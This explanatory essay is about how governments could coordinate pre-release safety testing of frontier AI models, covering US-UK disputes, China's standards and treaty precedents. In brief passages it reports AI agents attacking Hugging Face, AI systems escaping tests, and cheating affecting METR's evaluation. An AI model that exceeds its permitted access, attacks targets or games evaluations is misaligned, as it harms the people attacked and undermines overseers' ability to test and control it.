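The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays *Politico*'s report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got them. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies." A Reuters story carried by Deccan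 Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), links the request to White House concerns about the cybersecurity risks of stronger models.

This makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown software flaws will find them in government systems too, and it is safer if few people have the model until those flaws are fixed. But Britain and the United States already share some of their most sensitive intelligence, so the argument applies less to AISI than to most foreign testers. The official said the policy had been to review every new frontier model first. If so, the policy had not always excluded AISI, which tested GPT-5.6 before its general release in July.

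The request at least partly explains why AISI did not test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to some American organizations, and said it was working with the government to include international partners. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic declined to submit two models within a month.

The White House had dropped the request by October 11, according to a *Telegraph* report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. AISI tested Mythos 5.2. However, if it had to wait for the reversal, it had at most 29 days before the November 9 release, while METR had at least 47.

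Governments find it hard to work together when they test in sequence, even if the first one acts in good faith. If American officials test for 30 days and British officials can't start until the Americans finish, the developer has to wait 60 days to give both the same time. A developer with a fixed launch date would probably shorten the second test or skip it.

An agreement could give both institutes access on the same day while limiting what they see. The home country would run any classified tests and tell the other members only that it had done so. Foreign testers would run the common tests on the developer's computers without receiving the parameters, because each extra copy would give thieves another target. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, says that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports.

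The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar arrangement, called managed access. A country can cover sensitive equipment and put away unrelated documents during an inspection, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' concerns. With AI, it would be harder to separate what is secret from what can be inspected, because the secret may be the dangerous skill that testers have to measure.

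### Disagreement about which dangers matter

China checks chatbots before release, but mostly for different dangers. Under its technical standard, a developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination and revealing trade secrets. The developer then draws 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is not supposed to answer. To stop developers from making it refuse everything, the standard limits refusals to 5% of a set of acceptable questions, including some about Chinese politics and history. Officials then run their own tests before registering the service.

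Chinese officials therefore have more practice than American ones at making companies wait for a test. But a 90% pass rate allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but a model that usefully answered a tenth of questions about making biological weapons would be very dangerous. The rules also leave out models that a company uses only internally or doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

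Governments want AI models tested for different risks. Trump's June executive order covers only hacking, while the EU is also concerned about large-scale manipulation. A shared rule that covered every country's concerns would be long, and democracies would not agree to test models for disloyalty to the Chinese government.

Governments could instead agree on a few dangers that threaten all of them and leave the rest to national law. Biological weapons and hacking are good candidates, since a pandemic or a computer worm can easily cross borders. Loss of control may be another. A Chinese safety framework from September 2025 lists it among the dangers of AI, though the framework is voluntary for companies.

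Xi and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, have both said that humans must keep control of AI. Agreeing on how to test for that is much harder. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a November letter from AISI to Burnham, which said "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable AI systems. A first agreement on loss of control might have to specify what access testers get and how they report results, and leave the passing score to a later one.

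### No international body has the authority

Since 2023, governments have discussed AI safety mainly at summits whose declarations are not binding. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration about the dangers of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also agreed with leading developers to test models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks, but China again did not join.

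They still hadn't agreed on any such thresholds by the Paris summit in February 2025, which was mainly about economic opportunity. China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. All three endorsed the declaration from the Delhi summit in February 2026, but it was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

Government testers have made more practical progress. The US and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024. That November, institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network to compare methods, and they have since run several joint exercises. The network could develop the common tests for a shared rule. But China isn't a member, and the network has no power to obtain a model that a developer or its government wants to withhold.

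Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to reach a broader agreement in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relays his argument that Britain could be an honest broker. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for what he calls the Manchester Compact:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
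- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The third aim comes closest to a testing rule. But the announcement doesn't say whether the checks should happen before release, how long they should last or what would happen to a developer that refused them. AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and these details could fill some of the gaps.

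The G20 is a reasonable place to negotiate because it includes the home countries of all the leading developers. But it works by consensus and can't pass binding law, so the United States or China could block an agreement or ignore it afterward. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing British protections before the negotiations end, according to Business Quarter.

Countries could share a testing rule without a world regulator. Each government could write the same minimum testing requirement into its own law, and the national institutes could do the tests. An international office would then only have to maintain the list of tests, train inspectors and publish which members were following the rule.

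### Models change faster than treaties

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, The Straits Times reports. If Anthropic keeps up its recent pace, it will release five more generations of models by then. A treaty would probably take longer, since countries also have to ratify it.

AI could also start to advance much faster. In the takeoff scenario that Gan models, racing labs take about 15 months to get halfway from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists, and about three months to get the rest of the way. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. The scenario is an illustration, but if it is roughly right, tests that governments chose at the start would be out of date when the world most needed them.

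Governments can deal with part of this problem by putting lasting duties in the treaty and the tests in an annex that is easier to change. The treaty would guarantee testers time and access, while experts from the member countries would update the tests. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, works somewhat like this. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change normally binds all of them six months later without new ratification.

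Anthropic releases more than two generations of models in six months, so experts would need the power to add an urgent test within days, with governments able to overrule them later. Many governments would dislike giving experts this power, but they would accept it more easily if the test could delay a release by only a week or two.

### What made earlier agreements possible

Countries have agreed on common safety rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear material, but each agreement depended on conditions that AI only partly shares.

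| Agreement | What made it possible | Whether AI has it |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation standards, since 1944 | Airlines need permission to fly to other countries | Partly, since countries can block sales but not downloads |
| Harmonised drug testing, since 1990 | National regulators already required tests, and companies wanted to avoid repeating them | Not yet, since few countries require tests for catastrophic risks |
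| Nuclear inspections, since 1957 | Bomb material is scarce and measurable, and both superpowers wanted to stop its spread | Partly, since advanced chips are scarce but models are easy to copy |

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's aircraft certificates if those certificates meet common minimum standards. A country that falls short risks having its planes turned away. The United States, for example, checks whether foreign aviation authorities meet the standards. If an authority fails, airlines from its country can't start new services to American airports. Governments could treat AI companies' products the same way, though an open-weight model would be much harder to turn away than an airplane.

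Drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States began working with the industry in 1990 to align their testing requirements. They agreed on how companies should run studies and present the results, but each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Companies supported the work because it spared them duplicate trials. AI developers have little to gain from similar work while most countries require no tests. If several countries passed different testing laws, developers would probably start asking for a common standard. National laws could therefore make an international rule more likely, which gives governments a reason to pass them without waiting for one.

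Nuclear inspections are the usual model for proposals to control AI, but they began with a bargain that would be hard to repeat. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons and don't have to accept the same inspections. A similar exemption for the two leading AI powers would leave out the countries that most need inspecting.

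The United States could offer China more chips in return for inspections, but that would give up part of the lead its chip controls protect. AI models are also harder to keep track of than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors consider eight kilograms of plutonium enough to make a bomb, and they check whether that much is missing from a country's stocks. The same check wouldn't work for a model, because it has no weight and stealing a copy leaves the original in place.

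Even nuclear inspectors missed a large secret program in Iraq, which had been working on a bomb at sites it had never declared. They discovered it after the Gulf War in 1991, and governments responded by giving inspectors broader access under a new protocol in 1997. A first agreement on AI testing would probably have gaps too, so it should include a way to strengthen inspections without restarting negotiations.

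### Steps short of a treaty

Governments can accept each other's test results without a treaty. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories follow common methods and pass inspections. Each government still decides what to do about the chemical. If the United States, Britain and the EU each required 30 days of AI testing, one after another, a developer would wait 90 days, but it might wait only 30 if they accepted each other's results.

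Developers might then choose whichever institute was easiest to satisfy. To prevent this, the institutes could check each other's work, and a country could reject another's result if it published its reasons for doing so. The institutes would also need common methods, because two honest institutes using different methods could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

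Joint testing would help them settle such differences. Two institutes could test the same snapshot at the same time, one focusing on hacking and the other on biology, and then repeat a few of each other's tests. The United States and Britain have done this before and could start again quickly. To avoid another dispute like September's, they should agree in writing that both get the model on the same day and that neither government can withdraw the other's access without giving a reason and an end date.

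Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This could let a country learn about a model's dangers without building its own testing institute, though AISI could share only what developers allowed.

Shared incident reports would be valuable even between rivals. Airlines and governments have improved aviation safety partly by investigating accidents to prevent the next one, rather than to assign blame, and by publishing their findings. In October 2026, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The government could pass relevant reports to other countries, but it would have to time them carefully because a report on an unrepaired flaw also shows readers how to exploit it. Officials might share the type of incident at once and the details after the developer has fixed the problem.

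The US-China channel could first cover incidents that one government might mistake for an attack by the other. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Chinese officials might reasonably have suspected American spies. The two governments could agree to notify each other within hours when an AI system escapes a test or attacks a target in the other country. Neither would have to reveal how its models work or admit foreign inspectors to its data centers.
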